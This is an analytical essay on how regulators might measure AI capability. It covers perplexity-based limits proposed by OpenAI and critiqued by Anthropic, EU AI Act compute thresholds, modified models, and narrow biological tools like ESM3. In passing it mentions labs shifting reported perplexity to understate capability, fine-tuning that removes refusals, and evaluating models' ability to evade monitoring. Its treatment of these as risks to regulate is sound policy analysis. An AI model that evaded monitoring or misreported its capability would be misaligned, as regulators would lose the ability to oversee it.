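In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the reasoning behind the proposal. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because predictable text takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data. If so, progress in compression should be a good guide to progress in AI.

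Pachocki also published OpenAI's own loss figures, which OpenAI measures on internal code that it keeps out of training, as The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

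Pachocki's essay appeared on 22 November. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they describe perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ", but do not say where the first limit should be or who would check that laboratories respect it.

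Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it is available before the later stages of training and will not reach a ceiling soon, since a model can always predict text a little better. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which compute does not. Two models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal if one developer has better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a personal comment by a researcher at the testing organisation METR that makes the point about efficiency.

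### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit, which the Japanese news site oaoage summarises in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

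One is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, apparently a version of Epoch's:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

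GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by more than 15 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140.

Another drawback of perplexity is that a developer can shift it by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, even though the model could be arbitrarily capable. Subtler versions of this might let a laboratory report a perplexity that understates its model's capability.

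Kaplan also worries that if laboratories agreed to cap pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. A simple equation based on each model's perplexity and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in Epoch scores. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that progress (between 35% and 75%, allowing for uncertainty) would have continued at a fixed perplexity. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading closed models. The result might not hold under a real cap, because laboratories would move money and staff to the later stages of training.

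Loss is also hard to compare between laboratories because each one measures it on its own private code. Outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not how low they are. Don't Worry About the Vase adds that loss depends on how each model divides text into tokens. The problem looks solvable. Ivanov adjusted for the tokens and ran every model on the same texts, and the results barely changed between code, web pages and other material. Ivanov could download those models, but testing closed ones this way would require giving someone outside the company access. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's reply raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

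The two companies' proposals overlap. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also wants to use loss, along with measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They disagree mainly about how heavily to weigh loss, and Kaplan has the better evidence on that point. People use finished models, and the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the index is too large for a regulator to ignore.

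### Is there one general capability?

All these measures assume that it makes sense to describe a model's capability with one number. Psychologists have long argued about a similar idea about humans. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to a general factor of intelligence.

Language models show a similar pattern. In the data of Hobbhahn and colleagues, the first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation in scores, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If scores on the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, each component would account for about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found one to three dominant factors. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, whose method the proposal follows, found that the first three components together explained 97% of the variation in their own data.

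The 69% is a rough figure because the faulty results distort it. QwQ has near-zero marks alongside a high programming score, which makes the benchmarks look less related than they are. The estimates for missing results probably have the opposite effect, since they came from the same kind of analysis and so fit its pattern.

A more serious problem is the mixture of models. The 33 models range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and the newer ones tend to be better at everything because their developers used more data, more compute and better methods. If we measured the height, vocabulary and running speed of children aged four to sixteen, a single factor, age, would explain most of the differences, but it would tell us little about a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, a factor that separates old models from new ones may explain little of the difference between this year's best. Hobbhahn and colleagues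 also warn that results can be unstable because the populations of models and benchmarks are volatile.

The perplexity figures also show that models with the same loss do not score about the same, so general capability does not come entirely from pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress must have come from training after pretraining. A single factor could still describe the results, but it would have at least two causes, which a developer can work on separately.

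The evidence for a general factor is good across language models from several years, but much weaker among the leading models from a single month. It is also limited to language models. A protein-design model cannot answer mathematics or programming questions, so these methods give it no meaningful score, however good it is at biology.

### When strengths are uneven

Very different models can have the same total score. If GPT-4o were 20 percentage points better at the science questions and 33 points worse at programming, its score on the formula would still be 0.98. A regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know about the first change, and one worried about cyberattacks would want to know about the second, but the total would not reveal either change.

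Real models differ less than that. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored nearly the same, at 1.83 and 1.78, but DeepSeek-V3 was almost ten points better at the hardest mathematics and Claude was more than five points better at programming.

Morris and colleagues think the order in which a system gains skills may matter for safety, for example if it acquires strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. They recommend that documentation for frontier models show how a model's level varies across tasks, so that users and policymakers know what to expect. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn against judging general capability by mathematics tests alone, and against adding programming tests to an assessment of biology.

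A single number is useful for ranking general-purpose models, and hard to avoid, because a regulator has to decide which of them count as the most capable. The separate scores are more informative for judging a particular danger, but they may still not be enough, because none of these four benchmarks tests whether a model could help someone do harm.

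## Where is the capability line drawn, and how long does it hold?

Capability scores rise by degrees, but the extra duties for providers of the most capable models either apply or don't, so legislators have to draw a line. The EU based its line on training compute. Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a hundred times the threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as having systemic risk, and its provider must test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

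### Why legislators count compute

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the relationship as a power law, meaning each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by roughly the same factor. They call it a solid trend but not a strict law.

Other measures of capability also follow this trend, but compute is easier to use. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that compute is quantifiable, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts. For example, 20,000 chips that each run for 100 days at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second will perform about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the line.

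The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that this duty begin when a provider commits the resources for a training run. They add that providers need clearer guidance on how certain they must be that a model will reach the threshold.

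### Contesting the class, and designation below the line

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally". The provider has to show that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A provider might succeed if a training method failed and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP turned out no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

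The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, using criteria such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

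### Has the Commission changed the threshold?

The Commission had apparently not changed the threshold by early December 2026, although it can do so by delegated act and has discussed it for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted one that is easier to use.

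An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

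The delay matters because Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Legislators chose the threshold in 2023, when very few models had reached it. As more developers can afford training runs that large, the threshold covers models that are no longer among the most advanced.

### The case against compute

Better algorithms and data let a developer get more capability from the same compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that capability can depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a FLOP count misses. Their own results contain a striking example. Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 five months later. Both companies published the figures needed to estimate training compute with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens:

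| | Llama 3.1 (405B) | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Above 10^25 FLOP? | Yes | No |
| Score on the four-benchmark formula | 0.52 | 1.83 |
| Above GPT-4o's score of 0.99? | No | Yes |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much compute as training Llama, partly because DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. It still scored much higher than Llama, so the compute threshold and a threshold set at GPT-4o's score would put the two models in opposite classes. One pair of models is not enough to estimate how often this happens, and the scores come from a table with known errors. But the gap in compute is large enough that small errors in the estimates would not change the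 result.

Distillation can widen the gap between compute and capability, because the official count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. In the tests by Burden and colleagues, a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters outscored the same Llama model. If its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba reported for that generation of Qwen models, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

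What a model can do also depends on the computation used when it runs, which the threshold does not count. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 7% on GPQA-diamond under a tight token limit, but 71.5% in DeepSeek's own tests with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Its training compute was the same in both cases. The 7% mostly reflects unfinished answers, so the comparison exaggerates how much extra reasoning adds to ability. Still, the model is far more useful to users who can pay for long answers.

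Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute does not measure risk either, because factors other than capability affect how risky a model is. Cohere develops language models and would have more duties if one crossed the threshold, but the point is sound. CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds. The Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems, and CERRE considers thresholds based on a single quantity a significant shift away from that approach.

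### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of the threshold accept much of this. They argue that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide how dangerous those models are. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying them. Such a filter can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone checks the results.

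This reply works well for models that cross the line without being especially capable, because their providers know about the problem and have a reason to produce the evidence. It works less well for capable models below the line, because their providers gain nothing by coming forward. The Commission would have to notice a model like DeepSeek-V3, test it and defend a designation. That is feasible for a famous model that anyone can download, but much harder for one that a company uses only internally.

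The threshold's defenders are probably right that no other measure available before training works better. But capable models below the threshold will become more common as methods improve, so the Commission will have to rely more on its power to designate them. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold regularly, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

### Relative and absolute lines

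Legislators can draw a *relative* capability line, which covers models as capable as the most advanced ones, or an *absolute* line, which covers models able to cause a given harm. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. But the 10^25 threshold is a fixed number, so the Commission has to keep changing it to match the definition.

Whether the number should go up or down depends on which kind of line it represents. Suppose that developers need half as much compute each year to reach the same capability, and that the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. These rates are only for illustration:

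| | At the start | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the original capability | 10^25 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Compute of the largest training run | 10^25 FLOP | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the threshold towards the number in the lower row. One concerned about a danger that appeared at the original level of capability should lower it to the number in the upper row. France and Germany's request for a higher threshold fits the Act's relative definition, but would be a mistake if the aim were to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability.

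Hobbhahn and colleagues designed their benchmark method for a relative line. They propose updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. A benchmark should be dropped once the three best models score within one percentage point of full marks. The authorities should then set the threshold between the weakest model they still consider "most advanced" and the strongest model they do not. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will leave the class as a result.

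Their table lists 33 models, nine of which are in the class when GPT-4o is the reference model. If the authorities made DeepSeek-V3 the reference at the next update, only five would remain. GPT-4o would no longer be in the class, although it would still answer the same 44% of the hard science questions correctly and could help a user with the same tasks as before.

A model might not stay in such a class for long. If the class covers every model within ten points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the record rises by 16.6 points a year, the estimate cited earlier, a model that sets the record will leave the class about seven months later. Updating the class every six months would then replace most of its models each time, and updating it every two years would leave it full of models that no longer fit the definition.

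### Should an unchanged model leave the class?

There are good reasons to drop older models from the class. People understand the abilities of the most advanced models least, and by the time a model is two years old, thousands of users and researchers have examined it. Removing one old model from the market also prevents little harm if dozens of others can do the same things. A class defined relative to the most advanced models keeps the number of regulated providers small, so the AI Office can concentrate on new models.

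These reasons are weaker when the concern is a specific harm. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen when it was released, it can still do so after better models appear. The release of similar models may increase the overall danger, since more people have access to the ability. Removing the model from the class would be reasonable only if something else had reduced the danger, such as better screening of orders for genetic material.

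An absolute line avoids this problem because other models' progress does not affect it. Anthropic used one in a draft bill for the US Congress in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release if it found an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The numbers are precise, but applying them still requires predicting what people will do with an unreleased model. Some AI safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

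The same draft classified models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. The technology investor David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection is fair if the line is supposed to identify the frontier, because a fixed amount of compute becomes easier to afford. It would be a poor objection to a line based on a proven danger, because the law would have more reason to cover a hundred start-ups if each could build a model that helps people make biological weapons.

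A law can use both a relative and an absolute line. A relative line suits dangers that nobody has identified yet, which are most likely to appear in the newest models, while an absolute line is better for dangers that researchers can describe and test for.

### The falling cost of using a given capability

A capability also becomes cheaper to use over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen about 47-fold over 18 months.

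This is the cost of running a model to answer questions, not of training one, so it does not follow that developers need 13 times less training compute each year. If a developer halves a model's parameters and doubles its training tokens, the training compute stays the same by the usual formula, but each answer takes about half as much computation. Cheaper chips and more efficient software also reduce the price of an answer, even if no one trains a new model.

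The cost of use still matters for classification. If an ability costs $1,000 each time someone uses it, few people will use it for fraud or repeated attempts at a cyberattack. If that price fell 13-fold each year, it would be about $6 after two years. Under a relative line, a model might drop out of the class just as its abilities become affordable to almost everyone. An absolute line would still cover those abilities, but it would also apply to more and more models, including small ones that people run on their own computers, and regulators would find it harder to enforce duties on every provider.

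### When a modified model counts as a new one

A model's class can also become outdated when someone changes the model. Companies often download a general-purpose model and fine-tune it, or train it further, for their own customers. If each of these companies counted as the provider of a new model, thousands of them would have duties meant for large developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a page summarising its 2025 guidelines, therefore limits the duties to companies that make significant modifications.

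Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model should count as the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the company can add to the existing documentation without starting again.

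The Commission treats changes by the original developer differently. For legal purposes, it considers a model to be the same model whatever the developer does to it after the main training run begins. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as a later stage of DeepSeek-V3, even though the further training taught it to reason at length. The developer must still keep its documents and risk assessments up to date.

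Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original compute. The rule spares small companies, but it may miss important modifications that take little compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, which they also wrote as external experts for the Joint Research Centre, that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. Some fine-tuning methods also update only a small part of the model, so two companies could make similar changes with very different amounts of compute.

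Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. An examiner would test the original and the modified model on the four abilities that Burden and colleagues use to measure generality, then add up the differences between the scores. An alternative is to look only at the largest difference. Suppose a model scores 4.0 on every ability, and two companies modify it:

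| Modified model | Scores | Sum of differences | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at quantitative reasoning | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slightly better at everything | 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 1.0 for the sum, only the model that improved at everything counts as new, while with a threshold of 0.5 for the largest difference, only the one that improved at quantitative reasoning does. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, partly because it adds up over several changes in the same direction. This would stop a company from making a large change look small by releasing it in stages, provided the examiner compared the latest version with the original or kept a running total. They set no numerical threshold because they think policymakers should choose it.

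An examiner could instead compare the two models' answers to individual questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, which corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same average success would agree. If each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 for correct answers plus 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 for wrong ones, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.76, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always choose the same option with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

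Both behavioural tests take more work than counting FLOP, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an experiment to find simpler proxies. Researchers would modify several models to different degrees, measure how much their abilities change, and check whether a quantity such as the compute or data used predicts that change. For example, they could store the parameters of several models at 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit precision, which shrinks the models without further training. Nobody seems to have run this experiment to test the Commission's one-third rule.

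The sum of differences looks like a sensible measure of a general change in ability, but it is less suitable for the modifications that matter most for safety. A company could fine-tune a model on virology, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, without much effect on its comprehension or quantitative reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding a profile of tendencies in later work. They also note that an examiner can compare individual answers in a particular field. A regulator concerned about biological weapons could therefore compare how the original and modified models respond to questions about pathogens, including whether each refuses to answer, even if the modification took very little compute.

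## Can a narrow system do as much harm as a general one?

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk only if it is both general and highly capable, but narrow systems can also do serious harm. A protein-design model may be very good at a dangerous task. Software for detecting benefit fraud may be inaccurate and still determine whether a family can pay its rent, as happened in the Netherlands.

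### Is ESM3 a general-purpose model?

ESM3, an AI model from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence (its chain of building blocks), its three-dimensional shape and its function. A researcher enters what is known about a protein and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model completes a sentence. This lets drug developers compare thousands of designs on a computer before they make any. The model comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the company offers the other two only through its own service, which filters requests for safety.

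*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* compares ESM3's functions with a standard seven-step account of a biological attack and finds that the model could plausibly make four of the steps easier. These judgments are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. The seven steps also condense practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding detection, which may be the hardest part of an attack.

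The paper supports requiring ESM3's provider to assess and reduce such risks. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the Act gives that duty to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. ESM3 would therefore first have to meet the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which includes the undefined phrase "significant generality".

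ESM3 arguably counts as a general-purpose model under the Act. Other companies can build it into their products, and even its smallest version exceeds the billion parameters that Recital 98 treats as a sign of generality. It also performs several distinct tasks, including generating new sequences, predicting structures and labelling functions. The Act names biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development as examples of systemic risk, and Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output. The paper infers that the legislators had biological models in mind. That inference is a little hasty, because a general assistant can process biological sequences too.

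The objections are mostly about language. Recital 99 gives models that produce text, audio, images or video as typical examples. ESM3 also fails the output condition in the Commission's test because it doesn't generate language, images or video. In the Commission's guidelines, "language" clearly refers to text and speech, though one could also call a protein sequence a language. The guidelines also exclude models built for chess, weather or physical systems, and ESM3 is more like these than like a chatbot. Article 2(6) is a further obstacle because it exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption may not apply to ESM3, which also has commercial licences, but it could cover many tools from universities.

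Under the Commission's current reading of the Act, breadth within one science is not enough to count as generality. Article 3(63) is vague enough to allow it, but the definition is meant for models whose uses nobody can list in advance, and an inspector could describe ESM3 in one sentence as a model that predicts and designs proteins. If several tasks on the same material were enough, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and heat could qualify too. The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

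### Four ways to bring it in

The paper proposes four remedies:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk.
- It could revise its guidelines, for example by dropping the language condition or by adding a test for breadth within a specialised field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general.
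- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or its proposed Biotech Act.

The paper's preferred option is to combine designation with revised guidelines, because the Commission can do both without new legislation. But to designate ESM3, the Commission would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This would be difficult because no common test compares a protein model with a frontier assistant.

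Amending Article 51 would take longest but fits the problem best. People worry about ESM3 because it is capable in a hazardous field, and they would have the same reason to worry if it could do only one of its tasks. The first two remedies, however, make its legal class depend on how many tasks it can do.

### Does help with weapons require a general model?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* takes nearly the opposite view. The survey counts any national provision on serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a response to general-purpose AI, on the grounds that narrow systems do not carry this risk. It also defines general-purpose AI as not specialised for one function or domain. Under that definition ESM3 would be narrow, so by the survey's reasoning it could not pose the risk described in the other paper.

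The survey cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the risks of general-purpose models, but that report does not support such a sharp division. It counts some biological models as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to many tasks within their field. It also says experiments have shown that narrower tools could pose similar risks.

The two papers differ over what a person planning such an attack would need from AI. The survey assumes that serious help requires a general model, because a novice needs explanations, a plan and advice when something goes wrong, and only a general model can provide all three. The ESM3 paper assumes that a model that is very good at a few steps can be enough, because the user or another AI system can do the rest.

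Each assumption suits a different kind of user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) distinguishes between lowering barriers to entry, which lets more people use existing capabilities, and raising the ceiling of harm, which lets skilled people do something worse than they could before. The survey's assumption is reasonable when the concern is lower barriers, since someone who cannot interpret a protein-design model's output can do little with it. It is much weaker when the concern is a higher ceiling, because experts can use such a model without a chatbot explaining the basics.

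General models can also operate specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, warns that the combination may have capabilities that tests of either part alone would not reveal. Its brief draws on conversations with experts and contains no measurements of its own, but it cites a RAND study in which AI agents could already do some of the work of choosing and running biological tools. If this becomes routine, general models will make the dangerous capabilities of specialised tools easier to use, and it would make little sense to attribute the risk to the general model alone.

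The size of the risk is still disputed. Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) found in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the available studies were often speculative or used immature methods, and that they did not suggest an immediate risk from the language models or biological tools of the time. Both kinds of system have improved since, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes substantial uncertainty and points out that AI-generated designs often fail and need laboratory testing.

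This uncertainty is a reason for caution about ESM3, but it does not justify the survey's rule. Under that rule, no narrow system carries the risk, so a single specialised model that gave an expert serious help would disprove it. The rule is convenient and mostly harmless for sorting laws, though it would classify a law aimed only at protein-design models as a law about general-purpose AI.

### The lower threshold in the 2023 US order

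The United States tried to cover specialised biological models with a separate compute threshold. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on the training, security and safety testing of certain powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The order's general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" described a large model trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, but the interim thresholds applied regardless of a model's breadth.

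Applying the thresholds to ESM3 requires a correction. The ESM3 paper gives the training compute of the smallest version as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. Yet by the usual formula, 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that the paper reports give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The published figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the tests come out like this:

| Test | Smallest ESM3 (open to download) | Largest ESM3 (restricted) |
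|---|---|---|
| Recital 98: at least a billion parameters | Meets it | Meets it |
| EU test for general-purpose models: above 10^23 FLOP | Below | Above |
| The same EU test: generates language, or images or video from text | No | No |
| EU presumption of high-impact capabilities: above 10^25 FLOP | Below | Below |
| 2023 US order, biological data: above 10^23 operations | Below | Above |

The American threshold would have covered the version that the company already restricts, but not the one that anyone can copy. This made some sense because the largest version should do better on hard tasks, though the ESM3 paper reports that all three versions have the same core functions. A lower threshold might have covered the smallest version too, along with many harmless academic models.

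GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* raises the wider problem that nobody knows how well compute indicates a biological tool's capability or risk. It also notes that a handful of companies make the leading language models, while many research groups in many countries make biological tools, so self-regulation is less likely to work and a regulator has far more developers to find. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calls these tools "narrow but highly capable" and expects them to need different measures from frontier models.

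Besides using the threshold, the order told the Department of Homeland Security to identify which types of AI model might pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and to recommend how to oversee them (Federal Register, 2023). It also told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. This last measure has the advantage that nobody has to classify an AI model to apply it.

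President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), so these provisions had little time to work.

### The index of biological tools

An alternative to a compute threshold is to examine the tools one by one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, a research institute, did this in their Global Risk Index of September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and found 1,131 tools. They rated 57 of the most advanced for misusable capabilities, maturity and availability, then combined each tool's ratings into one score.

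RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results:

| Rating | Meaning | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | High concern, action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), gives the total as 1,107 tools, but the difference does not affect the ratings. It reports that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Eight of the 13 tools in the Red group (61.5%) were fully open source. Zakaria points out that nobody can recall a tool once its developer has released it this way. A separate study of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that only 3% had any safeguards.

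We cannot infer from the Red share how many of the other thousand tools are dangerous, because the researchers picked the 57 for being advanced. The index is also hard for outsiders to check because, according to Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, it does not list the tools assessed. We therefore cannot tell whether ESM3 was among them. The secrecy is understandable, since a public list of the most dangerous free tools would help people who want to misuse them, but a legislature could hardly attach duties to a class of tools whose members are secret.

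The index does not factor generality into its score, so a tool that does only one thing can be rated Red if that thing is dangerous and the tool is easy to get. RAND is now building an observatory to keep the ratings current, with summaries for the public and details for governments. It also plans a calculator to help developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but stresses that the result will not be a safety certificate.

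### Weak software and Dutch childcare benefits

The software involved in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal would not have stood out on any capability test. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be incorrect. The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect past applications, and officials checked the highest-scoring new ones by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no explanation for high scores, and that the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk.

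A check could be ruinous for parents, because the tax authority might demand the whole benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents, many of them on low incomes, as fraudsters. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That December, the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the scoring model.

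The model's limited ability was part of the cause. It could estimate that an application might contain an error, but it could not distinguish a parent who had forgotten a signature from one who was stealing public money. If 2,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a tool that flags 90% of them catches 1,800. If it also flags 10% of the honest applications, it puts 9,800 honest families under suspicion, 84% of everyone it flags. A more capable tool that caught the same amount of fraud but flagged only 1% of honest applications would put 980 honest families under suspicion.

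The software did not cause the scandal alone. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents together, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Under that rule, a model that was better at finding missing signatures would have ruined more families. A more capable model would have helped only if it had been better at recognising fraud.

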